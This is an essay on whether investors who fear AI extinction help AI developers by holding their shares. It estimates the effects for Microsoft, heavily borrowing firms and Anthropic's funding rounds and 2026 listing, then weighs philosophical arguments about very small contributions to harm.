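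Berk and van Binsbergen also tested their theory on the share prices of companies that joined or left the FTSE4Good US index between 2002 and 2021. The world's largest social index fund tracks this index. Joining it raised a company's share price by about 0.24 percent, which they could not distinguish from no effect.

This test can't settle the disagreement. The fund held about $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so it would have bought only about 0.03 percent of a company that joined the index. Even if each dollar of buying added a dollar of market value, the fund's purchases would have raised the price by about 0.03 percent, too little to detect in such noisy data. Other funds may have bought for the same reason, but they were also small.

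Both sides can accept that ethical investors have had little effect in total. They disagree about the effect per dollar, which is what matters for premise 2.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner, 2001) models whether companies change their behaviour under pressure from investors. A polluting company in the model can pay to clean up, after which green investors will buy its shares. It does so only if its share price would rise by more than the clean-up costs. With realistic numbers, green investors need to control more than 20 percent of the money before any company reforms, and the evidence at the time suggested that they controlled at most 10 percent. The threshold for AI would probably be higher, because a factory can install a filter and keep making the same product, whereas people who fear extinction usually want an AI developer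 to stop or delay building its main product.

Divestment may also become less effective over time. In a model described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2015), investors who push prices down by selling shares earn lower and riskier returns than those who buy them. The sellers' share of all wealth therefore shrinks, and so does their influence on prices. The model also implies that standard pay schemes give executives a reason to increase the harm their companies do and so attract a divestment campaign. One possible reason is that an executive who receives shares at a depressed price makes a larger profit when the price recovers.

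### Selling $300,000 of Microsoft

A participant in *Ethical AI investments?* tried to follow the whole chain for one investor. The discussion had started with somebody who sold their shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in AI doom. The participant estimated that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would cut the company's AI spending by about $500. The estimate assumes the following:

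- The sale lowers Microsoft's share price, then about $300, by one cent for one month.
- Microsoft pays 2 percent interest on its debt, and would pay 4 percent if its share price fell by two-thirds. In between, the rate changes in a straight line, so a fall of one cent adds 0.0001 percentage points.
- Microsoft owes about $60 billion, so a price that stayed one cent lower for a year would cost it $60,000 in interest. One month costs $5,000.
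- Microsoft spends about a tenth of its money on AI, so AI spending falls by $500.

The participant left new shares out of the estimate because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued. By that crude reasoning, a lower share price helps Microsoft, because it can buy back the same number of shares for less money. The participant thought several of the inputs were too high and said the margin of error was larger than the estimate.

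The weakest input is the assumed one-cent price fall, which can be checked against the research on single companies. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares. If selling $300,000 of them removed $300,000 of market value, the price would fall by about 0.004 cents, so the one-cent assumption is about 250 times too large. The one-month assumption may be much too short, though, because Gabaix and Koijen find that flows into and out of the market have long-lasting effects on prices. A fall of 0.004 cents would cost Microsoft about $240 a year in interest, so it would have to last about 20 years to cost $5,000. The first assumption makes the estimate too high and the second may make it too low, so the estimate is more reasonable than it looks.

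Spending $1,000 on Microsoft shares also can't make Microsoft more than $1,000 richer. If it did, Microsoft could make money by buying its own shares, and it would keep doing so until the advantage disappeared. Another participant argued more simply that a $1 purchase gives Microsoft at most $1, and only if Microsoft is the seller. The limit is useful because it doesn't depend on guesses about interest rates, but it is 60 times the estimated $5,000, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

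One objection was that a low probability of impact doesn't make the expected impact negligible. This is correct, and it undermines a common defence of holding AI shares, that the displayed price doesn't change when one person sells. Prices move in whole cents, so if a $300,000 sale has an average effect of 0.004 cents, it may be that about one such sale in 250 moves the price by a full cent and the rest do nothing. The participant who made the estimate accepted the principle but replied that the expected effect was itself negligible.

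Another participant compared the defence to voting for Hitler on the grounds that a single vote won't decide the election. The concern is that many people may reason the same way. If 10,000 investors each sell $300,000 of Microsoft shares, the effect is about 10,000 times as large, but so is the profit they give up and could have spent on something useful. If the forgone profit matters more than the effect for one investor, it also does for the group, unless the group is large enough to cross a threshold like the one in the green investors' model. Whether a contribution too small to matter can still be wrong is a separate moral question.

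Some participants pointed out that customers help these companies more directly than shareholders do. Nvidia profits when somebody buys a computer with one of its chips. A $20 monthly subscription to an AI model earns its developer $240 a year in revenue, so on the original estimate, selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares has about as much effect as cancelling a subscription for two years.

### The estimate with 2026 numbers

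By 2026, technology companies were spending far more on AI, and some were raising a lot of money to do it. The table repeats the calculation for two hypothetical companies. One is very large and can pay for most of its investment from its profits. The other is smaller, borrows heavily and sells new shares. The price falls come from the single-company research, and the interest rates come from the 2023 estimate. The calculation assumes that both companies spend every extra dollar on AI. That is an exaggeration, but AI probably does get a much larger share of an extra dollar than of an average one.

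| | Microsoft, 2023 estimate | Cash-rich company, 2026 | Heavy borrower, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | About $2.2 trillion | $3 trillion | $500 billion |
| Debt | $60 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| New shares sold in a year, after buybacks | None | None | $25 billion |
| Part of extra money spent on AI | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Price fall after a $300,000 sale | 0.003% for a month | 0.00001% for a year | 0.00006% for a year |
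| Cut in AI spending | $500 | $300 | $17,000 |

The cash-rich company loses a tenth of a cent for each dollar of shares sold. For comparison, the five largest American technology firms are forecast to spend an average of nearly $5,000 a second each on capital investment in 2026. Premise 2 looks secure for a company like this.

The heavy borrower loses almost 6 cents per dollar of selling. Of its $17,000 loss, $15,000 comes from the new shares and the rest from interest on its debt. A company that sells $25 billion of shares receives less for each one when the price is lower. If AI shares behave like a category, so that each dollar of selling removes $5 of market value, the loss rises to 28 cents per dollar in the first year. If professional investors immediately correct the price, as Miller argues, the loss is zero.

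Another reason the borrower's $17,000 is more likely to be too high than too low is that a company that needs $25 billion for data centres will usually sell a few more shares to cover a shortfall, not build slightly smaller data centres. Its existing shareholders then own a smaller fraction of the company, and AI spending stays the same. The shortfall reduces spending only when the company was close to deciding against part of the project, or had already sold as many shares as its owners would accept.

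### Which companies are short of money

The contrast between these two companies fits a rule that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave in 2023 in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He advised readers who fear AI not to invest in any company that could plausibly be short of funding, because the investment would give it more money and ambition and so speed up AI. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, because they had "essentially unlimited cash" and their share prices would hardly affect their funding. He pointedly left out Facebook, with an insult but no financial explanation.

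Since then, the companies on his list have started borrowing much more. Meta, Facebook's owner, sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's owner, each raised at least $15 billion from bonds the following month. The companies' cash, which seemed unlimited in 2023, looks more limited compared with the capital spending forecast for 2026.

However, companies that aren't short of money also borrow, because lenders offer good terms and interest payments reduce their tax bills. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026, which suggests that lenders trusted it. A better test of whether a company is short of money is whether it would build less if raising money cost slightly more. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft probably still wouldn't. They earn enough to pay for much of their investment, and they believe that falling behind in AI would be very damaging. A change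 of a hundredth of a percentage point in their borrowing costs is trivial by comparison.

Oracle, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year to build data centres for AI customers, about half of it by selling shares and securities that convert into shares. Oracle therefore depends on its share price in a way that Microsoft did not in 2023. Mowshowitz's rule gets this case right, because Oracle wasn't on his list of exceptions. The case also shows that a saver can't safely ignore shares in every large public technology company.

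Applying the rule requires regular checks, because a company can move from one group to the other within a year or two. An investor who bought shares under the 2023 exception and never checked again might now own part of a company that needs outside money. The rule also doesn't account for timing. Even a temporary fall in the share price can have a lasting effect, because a company that sells a 30-year bond in a month when its share price is unusually low may pay a higher interest rate for 30 years. Ordinary investors can't predict those moments well enough to act on them.

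### Why a small sale costs so little

Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case that divestment does more than its critics think in *Analyzing divestment* (2019). He explained the mechanism on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*), using the meat company Tyson as an example. Suppose Tyson wants to borrow a dollar and has found a willing lender. An opponent of Tyson borrows that dollar first and promises to pay back whatever Tyson would have paid, which is a way of selling Tyson's debt short. Tyson now has to find another lender, who already holds a lot of Tyson's debt and is therefore a little less willing to lend.

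Christiano compared this with giving up meat. If customers, workers and investors each gave a meat company 1 percent less of what it needs from them, its output would fall by about 1 percent, and each group would deserve part of the credit. He thought investors would deserve enough of it that a person who avoids meat on principle might also have reason to short up to $10 of meat company stock for each $1 they would otherwise have owned.

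Christiano estimated that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5. This is consistent with the upper limit from LessWrong, where a dollar of shares can change the company's funds by at most a dollar, because the two numbers measure different things. The limit applies to each dollar of shares that an investor buys or sells, while Christiano counted the money that an investor loses by having a worse portfolio, which is almost nothing for the first few sales.

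The invented example from the previous section shows why. The saver had $10,000 to invest and did best with about $2,600 of it in AI shares. Selling all of those shares would be as bad for the saver as losing $260. Selling a tenth of them would be as bad as losing about $2, because small changes near the best mix hardly matter. If the shares are in the heavy borrower from the table, selling that tenth cuts AI spending by up to $15 in a year, about six times the saver's loss. Selling everything cuts AI spending by up to $150, which is less than the saver's loss of $260. If the shares are in the cash-rich company, even the first sale causes the saver a loss larger than the cut in AI spending.

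Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to own somewhat fewer shares in companies that need money, but not a reason to own none. It also doesn't establish whether cutting AI spending by $15 is worth more than the $2 the saver could have donated to a good cause. An investor who thinks most AI spending is harmless will value that cut at much less than $15.

The ratio may be less favourable than he estimated. If anyone could cheaply shrink a company by selling its shares short, rival companies would have a strong motive to do it to each other. Laws against market manipulation might stop some of them, but we would probably still hear about it more often. Christiano told Wiblin that he hadn't done the analysis very carefully. He expected to conclude that divestment has a much smaller effect than campaigners usually assume but is still reasonable because it costs so little. Wiblin said that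 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, might have to admit they were wrong after years of calling divestment a waste of time.

### Selling compared with voting

A shareholder who sells also gives up a vote. Berk and van Binsbergen think this makes divestment counterproductive as a way to change how a company is run, since people who sell for ethical reasons usually care more about ethics than the people who buy from them. They instead recommend what Knowledge at Wharton summarises as buying shares in dirty companies and pressing the managers to change.

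*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, companies choose between a clean technology and a cheaper dirty one, and shareholders care at least a little about strangers. Voting leads to the best result for society if a majority of shareholders are socially responsible. Selling leads to that result only if everybody is significantly socially responsible, because otherwise selfish investors buy the shares at a discount and the company keeps using the dirty technology.

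A shareholder needs only a little concern for others to vote for a less harmful policy. Suppose a cleaner policy would cost a company $1 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if it passed. If they value a dollar to a stranger at only a millionth of a dollar to themselves, the $5 billion benefit is worth $5,000 to them, so they vote in favour. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, and then it produces the whole benefit. A shareholder who sells instead also bears a personal cost, but changes the company's behaviour only slightly.

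The result depends on shareholders agreeing about the harm, and shareholders of AI companies mostly don't. They have to be convinced by argument that an AI system might kill everyone, whereas they can see an oil spill. Many expect AI to do a great deal of good, and would vote against slowing it down even if they were perfectly altruistic. In the model, selling works better than voting when most shareholders are purely selfish, although neither generally reaches the best result in that case. Most shareholders of AI companies aren't necessarily selfish, but someone who fears extinction faces a similar practical problem, because the majority will vote the other way.

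Voting rules give ordinary shareholders even less influence at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, and Google's founders hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet. Other shareholders can't outvote them even if they all agree. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no such arrangement, but people who own their shares through an index fund usually let the fund's manager vote for them. Shareholder proposals in the United States are also normally advisory, so a company can ignore one that passes.

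In 2024, two shareholder proposals on AI nevertheless won more than a third of the votes each, though both failed. One called for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines for the technology, and the other called for Microsoft to report on where it gets its training data. These proposals dealt with jobs, privacy and ownership of data, which fund managers can treat as ordinary business risks. A proposal to stop building more capable systems would almost certainly do worse, because it would go against the main reason many investors own the shares.

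For an AI safety researcher, voting justifies a small holding better than a large one. Under rules the American securities regulator adopted in 2020, an investor who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could submit a proposal for shareholders to vote on. Owning $200,000 would give the same person 100 times as many votes, but still less than a ten-millionth of the total at a company worth $3 trillion.

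## Funding rounds, stock market listings and employee shares

In a funding round, a company not listed on a stock exchange raises cash by selling new shares to a few investors. Other buyers may be hard to find, because a new company often has only a plan to show. The company can also mention an investor's name to recruits and other investors, whereas Microsoft couldn't usefully do this with a saver who buys its shares through a broker.

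Premise 2 therefore needs a different defence for funding rounds. Professional investors may undo a saver's effect on the price of a listed share, but nobody does that in a funding round. An investor who claims that their purchase hardly helped the company must mean that somebody else would have invested about the same amount at about the same price and time. Anthropic is a good test of this claim because people who feared AI supplied much of its early funding.

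### Who paid for Anthropic's first years

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round of $124 million in May of that year. It planned to spend the money on research that needs a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about extinction from AI, led the round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists other investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

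The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a major donor to effective altruism. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic said it had about 40 employees at the time. When the exchange collapsed that November, FTX's balance sheet listed $500 million in Anthropic, so FTX probably supplied most of the round.

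FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. That money went to FTX's creditors and none went to Anthropic, whereas FTX's original $500 million investment had paid for chips and staff.

The best reason for an investor who feared AI to fund Anthropic was the strategy that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "race to the top". Anthropic is supposed to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can develop AI responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence of this strategy against Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions. They included deals for $500 billion of computing and the end of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better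 and defends the rest. He also argues that the strategy works much better if the company is at the frontier, which means that much of the spending that alarms his critics is part of the strategy.

An investor who accepts that argument doesn't need premise 2. An investor who rejects it but wants the profit does.

### Would somebody else have paid?

One person invited to invest in Anthropic's first round later wrote on LessWrong that they declined because they didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. By this account, the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and the company had invited a number of people from AI safety and effective altruism circles, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. When somebody asked for proof of the reason for declining, the invitee pointed to a comment from 2023, two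 years after the decision.

Another participant thought the invitee could have invested and said publicly that doing so wasn't an endorsement. The sum was trivial compared with Anthropic's other funding, so the founders would have become just as rich either way, and most investors would never have asked whether the invitee had bought shares.

A third participant replied that early investors were much harder to replace than later ones. They also said that endorsement from safety people had attracted most of Anthropic's early talent, and so accounted for a very large fraction of the company's value. They doubted that anyone could invest in Anthropic while calling it bad for the world, because companies exclude such investors from later rounds and usually expect them to keep quiet. They conceded that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice.

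Whether the sum was trivial depends on the date. In 2021, the $124 million from the first round was nearly all the money Anthropic had. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, and the first round was less than a tenth of 1 percent of that. Some conventional investors were involved early on. Schmidt took part, and Anthropic announced with the third round that a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital was joining its board. But in its first two years the company relied heavily on people who cared about AI safety. Without FTX's $500 million, it might have had to grow more slowly or give a large technology company more control.

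A smaller investor was easier to replace. Suppose somebody put $100,000 into the first round, and there was an 80 percent chance that another investor would otherwise have supplied it. The investment then added an expected $20,000 to Anthropic's funds, or about one part in 6,200 of the round. If Anthropic's later sales of new shares diluted the stake to a third of its original percentage, it was worth about $50 million when the company listed at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. If responsibility is proportional to money, the investment did more good than harm if $50 million spent on safety outweighs one 6,200th of whatever harm the round did. It would under many estimates of the harm, though nobody in 2021 could count on such a return.

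The investors' endorsement could change that answer, but its effect on recruits is hard to judge. Nolan confirms that most early employees came from the AI safety community, but that doesn't show that the investors' names attracted them. Anthropic's founding team already included people who had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper, and many recruits would have trusted them anyway. Tallinn's name probably added something, while an investor few recruits had heard of added almost nothing. The argument is stronger against safety-minded investors as a group, because recruits could hardly have missed a general refusal to invest.

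Some investors want influence as well as profit. The invitee had considered whether Anthropic wanted oversight from people worried about extinction, but the terms didn't fit that explanation. The investment would have gone through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools several investors' money, and its manager would have held the voting rights. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. The invitee agreed but noted that other arrangements pass the voting rights on to the investors.

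### The listing of November 2026

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports future commitments of about $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure, compared with revenue running at about $81 billion a year in October.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it lists, on 26 October. It planned to spend the proceeds on computing infrastructure, other capital spending, hiring and keeping staff, and general running costs, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.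 Someone who fears recursive self-improvement can't treat the proceeds as funding for an ordinary software company.

The shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) published the final totals the next day. The public and a group of business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all paid $83 a share.

| What was on sale | Shares | Money before fees | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
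| New shares for the public | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares for the public | 24 million | $1.96 billion | The seven co-founders |
| New shares for business partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Some earlier articles give a total of $107.3 billion for the sale because the banks had not yet used their option to buy another 147 million new shares.

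Even some of the largest share purchases added less funding than they appeared to. Google paid about $10 billion for its shares, but an earlier agreement had let Anthropic ask Google for another $20 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Zinner reports that the purchase cut the amount Anthropic could request to $10 billion. Anthropic did get the cash sooner and without conditions.

Buyers got very little say in how Anthropic would spend the money. The co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. An investor who wanted Anthropic to be more cautious would have needed to persuade the founders or the trustees, and could have tried that without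 owning a share.

### Buying a week later

Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering paid $8,300, of which about $8,100 went to Anthropic and the rest to its co-founders. Someone who bought 100 at the close on 27 November paid other investors $9,188, going by the price in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article about the shares.

The difference in counterfactual impact is much smaller. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Some received fewer than they expected because Anthropic gave priority to its existing backers. If one small buyer had dropped out, another would have bought the 100 shares and Anthropic would have received the same money.

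Together, the orders did increase the amount Anthropic raised. It first offered 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78, then sold 956.4 million at $83, not counting the banks' option. This raised about $20 billion more than the original offer would have at the middle of its price range. Each order added to the demand that made the larger sale possible.

The research on single companies suggests a rough upper limit on how much one buyer's demand helped Anthropic raise. Suppose each extra dollar of demand added a dollar to Anthropic's market value. The new shares sold to the public were about 6 percent of the company, so if the offer price fully reflected the extra demand, Anthropic would have raised about 6 cents more, on average, for each extra dollar of demand. The true figure was probably lower, because the banks set the price low enough that many buyers wanted more shares than they got.

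Buying shares a week later can also help Anthropic, mainly by raising the value of the shares it gives its staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If it pays each of them an average of $1 million a year in new shares, an invented figure, it issues $5 billion of shares a year, or about a third of 1 percent of the company. A purchase that adds a dollar to the market value saves Anthropic about a third of a cent a year for as long as the effect on the price lasts.

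| Spending $10,000 on Anthropic shares | Cash Anthropic receives from the buyer | Estimated extra money for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2021, with an 80% chance of a replacement | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| At the listing | About $9,800 | Up to $600 |
| A week later | Nothing | About $30 a year |

Waiting a week therefore greatly reduces the help, but the help was already small. The early money also mattered more than the first row shows, because an extra $2,000 in 2021 went to a company that was trying to get started, while an extra $600 in November 2026 was added to well over $200 billion in cash and investments.

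Waiting would achieve less if a whole group of investors did it. Those who bought in the offering paid $83 partly because they expected that they could resell the shares. If many people are known to avoid offerings but buy soon afterwards, investors will pay more in the offering and sell to them later. The company then gets almost as much money as if the group had bought in the offering. One saver who waits without telling anyone avoids this problem because nobody can anticipate the purchase.

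People who waited to buy shares also could not predict what they would pay. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $73.85 on 25 November (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*), so someone who bought at that price paid less than the people who had funded the company. By the close on 4 December the price was $126, about 52 percent above the offer price.

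Many people who save in index funds will acquire Anthropic shares whatever they decide about when to buy, because the index provider MSCI added the company to its large world indices within two weeks of its listing.

### Pay in shares

Suppose an engineer will work for $1 million a year and the company offers $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in new shares. The company has $600,000 more cash than if it had paid the full salary in cash. It would be in the same position if it had paid the full salary in cash and the engineer had spent $600,000 of it on new shares. Paying employees in new shares is therefore a way of funding a company.

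Taking pay in shares instead of cash can help a young company a lot. If 40 employees each accept $300,000 a year in shares, the company saves $12 million a year, nearly a tenth of what Anthropic raised in its first round. Such a company may not find outside investors to replace that money. A listed company with demand for seven times as many shares as it offers can sell the employees' shares to somebody else and pay its staff in cash. So whether one employee took shares or cash made almost no difference to Anthropic's finances in late 2026.

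An employee's work usually makes more difference, for good or bad, than their shares do, unless the next-best candidate would have done much the same. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw that others would have missed may reduce the risk, while a brilliant pretraining engineer may speed up the development of dangerous systems. Neither effect changes if the company pays them entirely in cash, so an employee who thinks the work is harmful can't make it less harmful by turning down the shares.

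Turning down shares without asking for more cash helps the company. In the example, the engineer would do $1 million of work for $400,000, and the other shareholders would keep the difference. Refusing them may still be worthwhile for someone who needs to be independent, but it takes no money away from AI development.

### Giving shares back or selling them

The same problem arises with shares that have already vested. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has 10 million shares, each worth $100. A former employee gives back their 10,000 shares, worth $1 million, and the company cancels them. The company has the same staff, chips and customers as before, so it is still worth $1 billion, but each of the remaining 9,990,000 shares is now worth about $100.10. The other shareholders have gained $1 million between them, including about $200,000 for a founder who owns a fifth of the company.

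If the company keeps the returned shares to pay new staff, it saves up to $1 million in wages or in newly issued shares. Forfeiting is in effect a donation to the company and its owners, which is an odd choice for a researcher who believes they are endangering the world.

If the former employee sells the shares instead, the company receives nothing, and the seller can give the $1 million, less any tax, to an organisation that works to reduce the danger. Selling also tends to raise the company's cost of capital slightly, whereas forfeiting tends to lower it. For someone who thinks the company does harm, selling and donating is better than forfeiting on both counts.

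One good reason to forfeit shares is to stay free to criticise the company. A company may let departing employees keep their shares only if they promise not to criticise it, and the freedom to speak could be worth more than the money. Forfeiting also proves that a former employee no longer wants to profit, but giving away all the proceeds proves this too if people can check it.

An employee who leaves before any shares vest, as Coxon did at Anthropic, has no such choice. Staying until the vesting date would give the employee money to donate, but would also mean working for the company for a few more months. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on what the work does, so a safety researcher and a pretraining engineer could reasonably reach different answers.

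Selling also requires a buyer and permission. Before a listing, employees can often sell only when the company arranges it. After a listing, a lock-up usually stops them from selling for some months, so that many shares sold at once don't push the price down. Anthropic's lock-up was looser for ordinary staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes the schedule in a version of the prospectus from before the company enlarged the offering. That schedule let current and former employees, along with directors and officers who weren't founders, sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. Those shares were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Together with certain other shareholders, they could sell up to about 1.6 billion shares within 76 days.

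The co-founders have to wait longer to sell most of their shares. Apart from what they sold in the offering, they can generally sell nothing until spring 2027, when up to 29 percent of their locked-up shares becomes available. The rest may stay locked up until November. The prospectus warns that large sales by existing shareholders, or even the expectation of such sales, could lower the price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money by selling shares. If so, employees who sell and donate may make Anthropic's next funding round slightly more expensive.

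## Whether a very small contribution can be wrong

In the estimates so far, a dollar of existing shares adds between a tenth of a cent and a few cents to AI spending. Premise 3 of the defence is that such a small contribution does not make holding the shares wrong. A critic can accept those estimates and still reject the premise. The person who started *Ethical AI investments?* sold shares in four technology companies because they didn't want to invest in the end of humanity, although they didn't expect the sale to change the course of AI.

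That reason could mean that shareholders add to the danger, that they take part in something wrong whether or not they add to it, or that they profit from it. People often treat these charges as one, but they depend on different facts. For example, a shareholder who gives away the profits might answer the charge of profiting, but would not undo any help the company has already received.

All three charges require that the company is doing something wrong. Most moral views would condemn exposing eight billion people to a 10 percent chance of death without asking them. But someone who thinks a particular developer reduces the total danger, as many people at Anthropic do, doesn't think the company is doing a wrong that others could contribute to.

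### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 paper with that title. In one of his examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one of them to notice. If unnoticeable harms counted for nothing, no bandit would have done wrong on the second raid, even though together they stole a hundred lunches. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction.

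Derek Parfit developed the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand people each press a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause terrible pain. Parfit thought an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

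He did not think that everyone is responsible for an equal fraction of the result. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an example based on Parfit's, in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each is responsible for an equal fraction, each has saved five lives, so the fifth person was right to join the others instead of saving someone else, who then died. That can't be correct, because the 25 would have lived without the fifth person's help.

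The last section's calculation about a $100,000 investor in Anthropic's first round divided responsibility in proportion to money. That method assigns the investor too much responsibility if Anthropic could easily have replaced them, and far too little if the round would have collapsed without them.

Glover's reply shows that a tiny contribution can matter, but it doesn't show that a shareholder makes one. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the bowls, but Microsoft may have exactly as much money whether or not a saver buys its shares.

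### Thresholds and buffers

Some acts usually make no difference but occasionally make a large one. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would cause farmers to raise and kill 25 more chickens. The expected harm is therefore one chicken raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

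Suppose *n* people do something that causes a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*. If each has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering the harm, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. Nobody should do it if *B* is larger than *g*. This reasoning lets consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, condemn an act that will probably have no bad consequences.

Kagan admits that his argument fails if no single press of a torturer's button ever makes the pain feel worse, because then no press has any chance of being the trigger. He denies that such cases exist, but the philosopher Julia Nefsky has challenged his reasons. His argument fits extinction better than pain, because extinction either happens or doesn't.

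In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that 1 in *n* is often the wrong probability. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra T-shirt on average, it would need about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sale number 18,001. The actual chance is close to zero, because sales never come near that number.

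Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain many such buffers. Ranchers who lease scarce grazing land from the American government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a slightly higher price for beef doesn't lead them to raise more. An AI company that can't get enough chips or electricity is in a similar position. If it is also rich, a small change in its share price is about as likely to change its plans as one more customer is to change Richard's. A small change is more likely to matter to a company that has already sold as many shares as its owners will accept, just as one more customer is more likely to matter to Richard in a month when he has sold 17,990 shirts.

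Budolfson also claims that switching off the lights at home has practically no effect on how much electricity power stations produce. This example is less convincing, because a grid stores little electricity and must constantly match supply to demand. The stock market is similar in that it has no pile of unsold shares to absorb a purchase. Every buyer needs a seller, and the price may have to rise to attract one. If there is a buffer, it comes from the behaviour of professional investors or from the company's plans.

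People who think investors could slow AI together can't excuse each investor by appealing to buffers that absorb small sales. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) that the best reasons for an individual not to bother apply equally to the group. If a thousand researchers could sell all their AI shares and still be nowhere near changing a company's plans, selling is as pointless for the group as for one researcher. If selling together would give them a real chance of changing those plans, each seller contributes a thousandth of that chance on average.

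### How a few hundred dollars could matter

A very small chance can matter when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a saver buys $10,000 of shares in the heavy borrower from the earlier table, which adds about $570 to AI spending over the next year. Suppose also that a 1 percent increase in the five largest American technology firms' investment for 2026, or $7.6 billion, would raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The table shows the results for a world population of 8.2 billion, with the cash-rich company for comparison.

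| Effect of buying $10,000 of shares | Heavy borrower | Cash-rich company |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI spending | $570 | $10 |
| Increase in the chance of extinction | 7.5 in a trillion | 0.13 in a trillion |
| Expected deaths | 0.06 | 0.001 |

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, so somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year can expect to cause or suffer about 0.0001 deaths a year. By that measure, owning the heavy borrower's shares is as dangerous as 500 years of driving, and owning the cash-rich company's shares is as dangerous as about nine. If these numbers were right, "it's only a few cents per dollar" would be a bad defence of owning the borrower's shares and a doubtful defence of owning the cash-rich company's. The saver would need to show that owning the shares did enough good to make up for the harm.

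Nobody knows whether the numbers are right. The estimate of extra spending needs evidence that the company would build more if it had slightly more money, which its managers might be able to provide. The 1 in 10,000 figure is much harder to support, because it depends on how much extra spending speeds up dangerous capabilities relative to safety work, and on whether the lost time would have made people safer. Past spending and past models can help with the first question. The second depends on what governments and companies would do with a few more months, and there is no good record to judge that from.

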